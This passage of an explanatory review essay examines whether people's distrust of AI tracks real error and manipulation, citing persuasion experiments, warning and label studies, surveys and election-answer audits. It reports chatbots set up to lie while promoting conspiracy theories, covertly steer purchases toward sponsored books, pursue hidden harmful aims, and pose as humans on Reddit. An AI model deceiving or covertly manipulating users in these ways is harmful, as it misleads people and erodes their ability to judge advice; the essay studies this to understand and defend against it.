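The debaters had chosen the topics, and the coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

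The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

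The same research group had found signs of this in a 2025 study in *Science*, in which 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about political issues. The journalist Sarah Kuta reports that the most persuasive chatbots gave the most facts, and that those with the densest information also made the most inaccurate claims.

An honest advocate would also be expected to give a long list of facts, so none of this is manipulation by itself. It becomes a risk if listeners can't tell which facts are false. In the 2026 experiments, participants rated how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up", a direct measure of suspicion. These ratings had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05), so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. People who heard inaccurate claims were also just as likely to feel that they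 had learned a lot.

An automated system checked the claims, and its mistakes would have weakened the correlation somewhat. Participants also gave only one rating per conversation, which could contain dozens of claims. But accuracy varied widely between models, so there were differences for people to notice. Participants in the donation experiment found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which is hard to reconcile with hidden discomfort.

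### Trust in a chatbot that takes the user's side

In those experiments, the false claims were a by-product of arguing for ordinary policies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested outright deception in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In their first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards and was allowed to lie. The model argued either for or against the theory. An automated check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

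| Result | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0–100) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Share of its claims that were plainly false | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Strength of its arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Biased rather than unbiased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in generative AI (1–7) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

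People trusted the AI slightly more when it argued for the theories, whereas they would have trusted it less if distrust tracked risk. They also thought its arguments were better and saw no more bias in it. The difference in trust narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people warmed to the AI that argued for the conspiracy theory because it affirmed something they already half believed, while the AI that argued against the theory had to challenge them. A model that flatters its users might gain trust in the same way, although flattery is not identical to agreement. Jones and colleagues' assistant was more persuasive when it flattered people, but the researchers had not assigned the flattery at random. In the conspiracy experiment, the AI that agreed with people also lied more, so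 the design can't show how much trust agreement would produce on its own. Testing an AI that agreed with half-held beliefs that were true would help separate the effect of agreement from that of lying.

Suspicion did little to protect these participants, but other things helped. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points when promoting them, but still lowered it by about 11 when debunking them. Although accurate and inaccurate claims were found to persuade about equally well, a model that must stick to the truth has fewer good claims to offer for a false theory. One later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Once participants learned of the deception and the AI corrected its false claims, their belief in the theories fell below where it had started.

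### Steering purchases and personal advice

Commercial steering fits the definition of manipulation more closely, because the user thinks the chatbot is helping them choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to receive from a large catalogue, some using an ordinary search page and others using a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a sponsored book was no more likely than any other to suit the reader.

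Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books it favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing. The table shows the average score.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
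| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot persuaded without a warning, 22.3% of people reported noticing any steering, and 14.6% did when it also hid its intent. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it was promoting. Judging from the scores for the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, about 10% of its users reported steering.

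With active persuasion as the signal and the mere listing as the comparison, these rates give a rough d′ for manipulation of about 0.54 for the chatbot that persuaded without hiding it and 0.25 for the one that hid its intent. Suspicion therefore tracked manipulation here, but weakly, and even more weakly when the chatbot hid its intent. Participants gave their judgments of bias in answer to a question, and some may have noticed nothing until the researchers asked it.

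The chatbot that concealed its intent also sold far fewer sponsored books than the one that didn't, so a manipulator may have to choose between pushing hard and staying unnoticed. Even a weak ability to notice steering could then limit how strongly a company is willing to steer its customers, provided that those who notice go elsewhere.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot. It fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and the labels, so they may not have fully understood what those meant.

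In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) studied personalised advertising inside chatbot answers. Many participants said that the AI had influenced their decisions.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for help with everyday matters such as money, health or relationships. For some participants, the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making them depend on it or reveal private details. For others, it had a hidden benevolent aim or no hidden aim.

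The model moved people's beliefs by about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction when its aim was harmful, and hardly at all when its aim was benevolent. People probably agreed with the benevolent aims already, which left little room for change, so the difference doesn't show that harmful advice is inherently more convincing. Giving the model a profile of the user made no significant difference. Participants also rated their conversation partner, but the researchers analysed changes in belief rather than whether the harmful versions aroused more suspicion. Still, any unease participants felt was too weak to stop the influence.

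### Knowing that the source is AI

Labels that identify the source as AI barely affect persuasion, even when people believe them. In an experiment reported in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. A label attributed the argument to an expert AI model for some participants and to a human expert for others, while the rest saw no label. The arguments moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although 92% of participants said they believed the label they saw.

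Participants also judged the arguments equally accurate under every label, whereas labels slightly lowered perceived accuracy in the headline experiments. Calling the AI an expert may have offset this drop. The reported results cover agreement, perceived accuracy and willingness to share, so they don't show whether the AI label made anyone uncomfortable.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked in July 2026 with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and not to reveal that goal. It moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, which 97.8% of people later remembered. The label also barely changed people's warmth towards the chatbot or their sense of manipulation, which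 come close to measuring discomfort.

Telling people that they were talking to an AI could add little, because 98–99% of people in every group already knew. Any general unease they felt about AI did not stop the chatbot from changing their minds.

*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing political view when they thought AI had written it. They were also more willing to share it and felt less animosity towards the other side.

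### Knowing what the source wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This roughly halved the chatbot's effect, to 6.3 points.

These participants rated the conversation as more manipulative (by 0.62 on a seven-point scale), said they argued back more (by 0.49), and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. But they did not become significantly angrier, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. The disclosure seems to have worked mainly by making people think about what the chatbot was doing, and to have only modestly changed how they felt about it.

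A more general warning can have a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively. All participants then talked with a model that tried to change their view on a political topic. The warning reduced the change by 48% on average. In the pooled raw scores, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take added no significant protection. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so people could resist a particular attempt without becoming more suspicious of AI in general.

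Both experiments are good evidence that suspicion can reduce influence, but weaker evidence that it tracks manipulation, because every chatbot in them was set up to persuade. A warned participant might have resisted an impartial adviser just as much. Orchinik and Rand raise this problem themselves, and say that researchers still need to find warnings that make people more discerning instead of generally more sceptical.

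Suspicion of AI can make people more likely to keep a mistaken belief. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. ChatGPT changed fewer minds when the researchers had first described it as biased against the participant's party.

Other warnings hardly worked. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, belief in the theories still fell by 9.1 points among people who were told that the AI would try to persuade them. This drop was not detectably smaller than among people who weren't told. Only removing the evidence and counterarguments sharply reduced the chatbot's effect. In the bookshop experiment, people chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often when they saw the warning and "Sponsored" labels, but the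 difference was not statistically significant.

The experiments differ too much to show that warnings protect people from slanted political arguments while leaving accurate debunking intact, as we would expect if distrust tracked risk. The notice about the debunking chatbot mentioned only an intention to persuade, while the political warnings mentioned selective information or secret instructions. The bookshop result is also evidence against this pattern, because a warning failed to protect people from a slanted adviser. A single experiment could resolve the question by giving people the same warning before they talked with either an honest chatbot or a manipulative one.

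### How a doubted source can still persuade

The people who read the campaign chatbot's instructions had good reason to doubt it, but they still moved 6.3 points toward its position. This is partly because doubting a source doesn't refute its arguments. Someone who learns that a rail company wrote a chatbot's instructions still doesn't know whether the new line would take 4,000 lorries off the road. Unless they check, they can only give the claim less weight, so it still influences them somewhat.

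Some of this remaining influence is reasonable, since a biased advocate can have good arguments. But giving every claim less weight doesn't help the reader tell the good arguments from the invented ones.

People may also be less likely to argue back against an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had seen little point in trying to convince an AI because they thought it had no real opinions or a fixed position.

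Unfortunately, a person might dismiss a chatbot as a mere program and therefore not challenge its arguments. But this effect may depend on the subject. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which dialogues were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. People may defend such beliefs more keenly than a view about morning exercise.

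### Hidden arguments over eight weeks

Many people fear hidden influence more than open influence because they can't guard against an attempt they don't know about. The best field evidence on which changes people's views more comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), in which 3,160 participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

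The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

An effect as small as 1 point doesn't show whether participants noticed the hidden arguments. They may have sensed the slant and resisted it, or the policy may have come up so rarely that there was little to notice. Suspicion would explain the small effect only in the first case. Before telling participants the truth, researchers could ask what they had suspected, as Salvi and colleagues did with their book buyers.

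In the bookshop, by contrast, a chatbot that hid its intent still nearly doubled the share of sponsored purchases compared with the search page. Its users had come to choose a book and probably had no settled view about most of the titles, so the chatbot could try to influence their choice immediately. A chatbot that waits for economic policy to come up during eight weeks of recipes and emails has far fewer opportunities to persuade, and it has to overcome an existing opinion.

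Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into a persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

But hidden influence doesn't need anyone's agreement, so it could make up for its weaker effect by reaching more people. If a slanted chatbot moved every user by 1 point, it would have a larger total effect than an open campaign that moved people by 21 points, unless at least about one user in 21 (5%) agreed to talk to the open campaign. This assumes that those who agreed were as easy to persuade as the participants and that both effects lasted equally long.

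People can also object to hidden influence for reasons other than its strength. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored them to the age, gender, ethnicity and politics that the AI inferred from users' past posts. Some accounts claimed professional authority or a personal trauma. Users and moderators were angry about what the researchers had done, but they protested only after the experiment was over, too late for their anger to help anyone resist the comments.

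Felt distrust could matter more at an earlier stage, when people decide whether to talk to a chatbot at all. The experiments with warnings can't measure this, because the researchers paid participants and required them to exchange a minimum number of messages. Outside an experiment, someone who feels uneasy about a campaign's chatbot can close the window after the first line. They would avoid its misleading arguments but also miss its accurate ones.

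## Surveys, user reports and audits of systems in use

Surveys and user reviews cover people who decided for themselves whether to use AI, what to ask it and when to stop, sometimes over several years, whereas people in experiments use the chatbot they are given for as long as the researchers ask. Auditors put questions to the same commercial products and check the answers. But they rarely check the answers received by the people who report distrust, so this evidence seldom shows whether a given person distrusted the answers that were actually wrong.

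### Who distrusts AI, and who checks it

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. The sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. The researchers work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. More respondents called AI results trustworthy than untrustworthy, but only 11% called them very trustworthy.

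People who didn't use generative AI trusted it least, but users and non-users gave similar answers about how often it makes mistakes. Of all respondents, 70% said it does so at least sometimes. Non-users' lower trust therefore seems to come from something other than expecting more errors, such as a dislike of the technology. Some non-users may have tried AI, found an error and stopped using it, but the survey can't separate them from people who never tried it.

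General attitudes strongly predicted trust. Compared with people who had no concerns about AI, those who were very or extremely concerned had about a quarter of the odds of trusting its results highly and 4.6 times the odds of saying it often made mistakes. People who found AI very useful had 21 times the odds of high trust compared with people who found it useless. Enthusiasm may make people more trusting, or people for whom AI works well may have good reason to be both trusting and enthusiastic.

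People who were very familiar with AI were more likely than unfamiliar people to trust its results, and also more likely to say that it often made mistakes. These answers are compatible if familiar users have learned where the mistakes tend to occur. Their distrust would then track actual error, but nobody tested whether they could find the mistakes.

Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. Many checked because they knew AI made mistakes, because the task was important, or because an error would embarrass them at work. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that these people may not check an answer whose only errors are hard to spot. People missed many such errors in the experiments with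 right and wrong answers.

Others had stopped checking because AI had usually been right. A run of good results is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a system gives wrong answers at a rate e, and its errors are independent of each other, then:

chance that n checks find no error = (1 − e)ⁿ

Auditors found an error rate of 13.9% for chatbot answers about voting in October 2026. At that rate, someone who checks ten answers has a 22% chance of finding no errors, and someone who checks 20 has a 5% chance.

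People may also exaggerate how much they check. In Ryser and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT users, 38% said they always verified its output and 51% said they verified it selectively. But some who claimed to verify everything also admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. The same paper cites an industry survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people opened none of the sources they were offered.

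### Advice to trust one's intuition

Drawing on an online questionnaire with mostly open-ended questions, Ryser and colleagues recommend that people use intuition to detect hallucinations, especially when they cannot verify an answer. The researchers suggest noticing whether the text is coherent, contradicts itself or seems implausible.

About two-thirds of the 187 ChatGPT users said they had encountered a hallucination. Of these, 58% said the main sign was poor content, and 5%, or about six people, said they had relied on intuition or common sense. Some others used intuition to decide when to check, and one wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct."

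Nobody checked the answers respondents had received. They could describe only the hallucinations they had noticed, so the survey has no count of the ones they missed or of the correct answers they rejected. Someone who caught 3 of 30 false answers by instinct could truthfully report that instinct had helped, and so could someone who caught 27. Ryser and colleagues warn that intuition can create unwarranted confidence.

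The advice to look for contradictions is reasonable, since people in two of the experiments described earlier relied less on answers that contradicted themselves, or trusted them less. Coherent language is a poor guide because false answers can be fluent too. Intuition is least reliable on subjects people know little about, which is also where they are most likely to need it.

One respondent had a better rule, and was more likely to check an answer when a mistake would do more damage, when they knew too little to judge it themselves, or when it seemed illogical. Only the last condition depends on the answer feeling wrong, so this person would still have reason to check a convincing answer about a drug dose.

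### Accusations in book reviews

Book reviews show what makes people suspect AI when no researcher has raised the subject. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model picked out 38 reviews that seemed to accuse a book of being AI-written, and 36 remained after a second check.

| Main reason for the accusation | Reviews |
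|---|---|
| Prose style | 8 |
| No evidence given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as strange images | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A change from the author's usual style | 1 |

Only two reviewers gave factual errors as their main reason, although complaints about errors were more common in the accusing reviews than in other critical reviews. Four reviewers treated bad writing as a sign of AI, whereas the heavy users of language models whom Russell and colleagues tested associated AI with flawless grammar.

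Accusations also varied by subject, appearing in 35% of critical reviews of books about generative AI but in less than 6% for every other category. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was in one of the three AI-related categories, compared with 4.4% for self-help, history and gardening. Reading about AI may make people quicker to blame it for a disappointing book. It's also possible that more of these books really were AI-written, since self-published books attracted more suspicion and may contain more AI text.

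Dibia could not establish which books AI had written, and detection software would not have settled the question. In research the paper cites on literary prose, leading detectors flagged 97% of text from a directly prompted model, but only 3% from a model fine-tuned on an author's work.

At least two of the accusations were wrong. One reviewer suspected AI in a book from 2018, and another thought a 2019 book read as if its author had copied it from ChatGPT, which was not released until late 2022. Both reviewers were probably describing writing they found formulaic. Readers who enjoyed an AI-written book without suspecting it would not appear among these critical reviews, so the study cannot show how often readers failed to notice AI writing.

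Some accusations alleged specific errors. A reviewer of a herbal guide wrote that its author did not exist and that it had "photos of the wrong plants". If the reviewer was right about the photos, the suspicion of AI coincided with an error that could lead to someone being poisoned. Any reader can check the photos against a botanical reference, whether or not AI wrote the book.

Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, interviewed 27 people aged 14 to 19 in the United Kingdom about screenshots from their TikTok and Instagram feeds. Some found AI images creepy, and an 18-year-old compared them to the uncanny valley. But a 16-year-old said it could take "a minute to realise that that's not real". Some AI clips in a comic genre called "Italian brainrot" seemed harmless but had anti-Muslim messages in their Italian text.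 Someone who doesn't read Italian could find the pictures funny or eerie without noticing those messages.

### Audits of answers about voting and news

Auditors do know which answers are wrong. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI products before the November 2026 midterm elections (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The testers took their questions from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. According to the nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline.

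Error rates differed greatly between products. About one in three of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. A voter who distrusted all seven equally would trust some too much or others too little.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A reader could not tell from such a date alone that it was wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. According to McQue, Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable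 results on the web interface.

ChatGPT did much better in an earlier audit. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's contained factual errors in autumn 2025. In a second round in January and February 2026, the auditors found no factual errors in 402 responses. The two organisations used different questions, states and standards, so ChatGPT did not necessarily get worse between February and October.

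In the second round, ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, though every candidate it named was real. A voter who doesn't already know the candidates has no reason to feel uneasy about an incomplete list.

In October 2026, only 8% of American adults said they were asking chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Many of the others may have had no questions or preferred their usual sources, so the low figure doesn't measure distrust. A breakdown of the same survey (Lee, 2026, *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*) shows that 40% of the chatbot users asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. It also shows that 71% used a chatbot to check claims they had seen elsewhere, so they were suspicious of the other source.

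Chatbots' error rates on news depend heavily on what auditors count. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites tests by NewsGuard in which ten chatbots made false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

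Naming the source of a news story seems even harder for AI systems. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), researchers found in 2025 that AI search engines cited incorrect news sources 60% of the time, and the chatbot Grok did so 94% of the time. A person could reasonably trust a chatbot's summary of a story more than its claim about who published it.

### Stated distrust beside measured error

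Trust surveys and audits rarely cover the same subject, let alone the same product. The closest match is on the AI summaries that appear above search results. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 46% of American adults who had seen such summaries did not trust them. On errors, States United cites a study of Google's summaries on general subjects, commissioned by *The New York Times*. The sources did not support the answer in 37–56% of cases, depending on the model.

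| Subject | Stated distrust | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| AI search summaries, general subjects | 46% of people who have seen them | 37–56% of answers unsupported by their sources |
| Google AI, questions about voting | No matching survey | 6.9% of answers wrong, then 0% a few months later |
| Seven AI products, voting logistics | No matching survey | 13.9% wrong or outdated; from one in ten to one in three for the products named |
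| Four chatbots, elections | No matching survey | Nearly 36% with a factual error |
| AI search engines, sources of news | No matching survey | 60% incorrect |

The similar figures in the first row don't show that distrust matches error, because the 46% is a share of people and the 37–56% is a share of answers. Even if everyone knew that the summaries were wrong 10% of the time, some people would call them trustworthy and others would not, so the share who distrusted them could be almost anything. An answer may also be correct even if the page doesn't support it.

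The same 46% would look far too high compared with the 0% error rate for voting questions. Whether a national distrust figure is too high or too low therefore depends on the task and how often the system gets it wrong.

The cost of a mistake matters too. If checking always reveals the right answer, it is worthwhile when:

chance of error × cost of acting on an error > cost of checking

Suppose a voter can check a registration deadline in 2 minutes, and would give up 5 hours to avoid missing it. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error that would make her miss it is above 2/300, or about 0.7%. The share of answers that could mislead a voter, 5.9%, is well above that. If she instead asks which film won an award in 1994, and a wrong answer would embarrass her for only 5 minutes, a 2-minute check is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 40%. She could sensibly distrust the first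 answer and accept the second, even if the chatbot were equally accurate on both subjects.

No published survey appears to rank public trust in the seven products on voting questions, so it is unknown whether people distrust the less accurate ones more. A trust ranking of only the three products with published error rates would be weak evidence, because it would match their accuracy ranking by chance one time in six.

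The public seems roughly right about which kinds of mistake are common. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 21% of people thought generative AI often got facts wrong, while 11% thought it often made typing or grammatical errors. That order is plausible, given how fluently these systems write.

### Groups and individuals

Even if surveys and audits matched perfectly, a correlation between distrust and error across groups would not show that anyone's distrust tracked error. Suppose students ask a chatbot about coursework and get 30 wrong answers in 100, while retirees ask about recipes and get 10 wrong in 100. If the students distrust half of the answers they get and the retirees distrust a fifth, the group that gets more wrong answers is also more distrustful, but people in both groups may still distrust right answers as often as wrong ones.

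| Group | Wrong answers distrusted | Right answers distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 15 of 30 (50%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| Retirees | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 53 of 160 (33%) |

The group that receives more wrong answers is also more distrustful, so pooling the groups makes people seem to distrust wrong answers more than right ones, with a d′ of about 0.25. But within each group, people distrust right and wrong answers equally, so d′ is zero. The students reasonably sense that coursework answers are risky, but neither they nor the retirees can tell which of the answers they receive to reject.

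An accountant who easily spots a chatbot's mistakes on tax questions may report high trust because she knows she can catch them. If many people were like her, the groups best at finding errors would report the least distrust.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret in real groups. McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. Yet in the October survey that Lee describes, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. Young people's pessimism may be about jobs or the environment rather than accuracy. It may also come from using AI more and seeing more of its mistakes.

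Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing people's survey answers with their chat logs. A study could go further by asking volunteers to rate their unease after each reply for several months, then having independent checkers grade the same replies. The researchers could then compare each person's unease about wrong answers with their unease about right ones. They would need many conversations, because at an error rate of 5%, a volunteer who rated 200 replies would have seen only about ten wrong ones.
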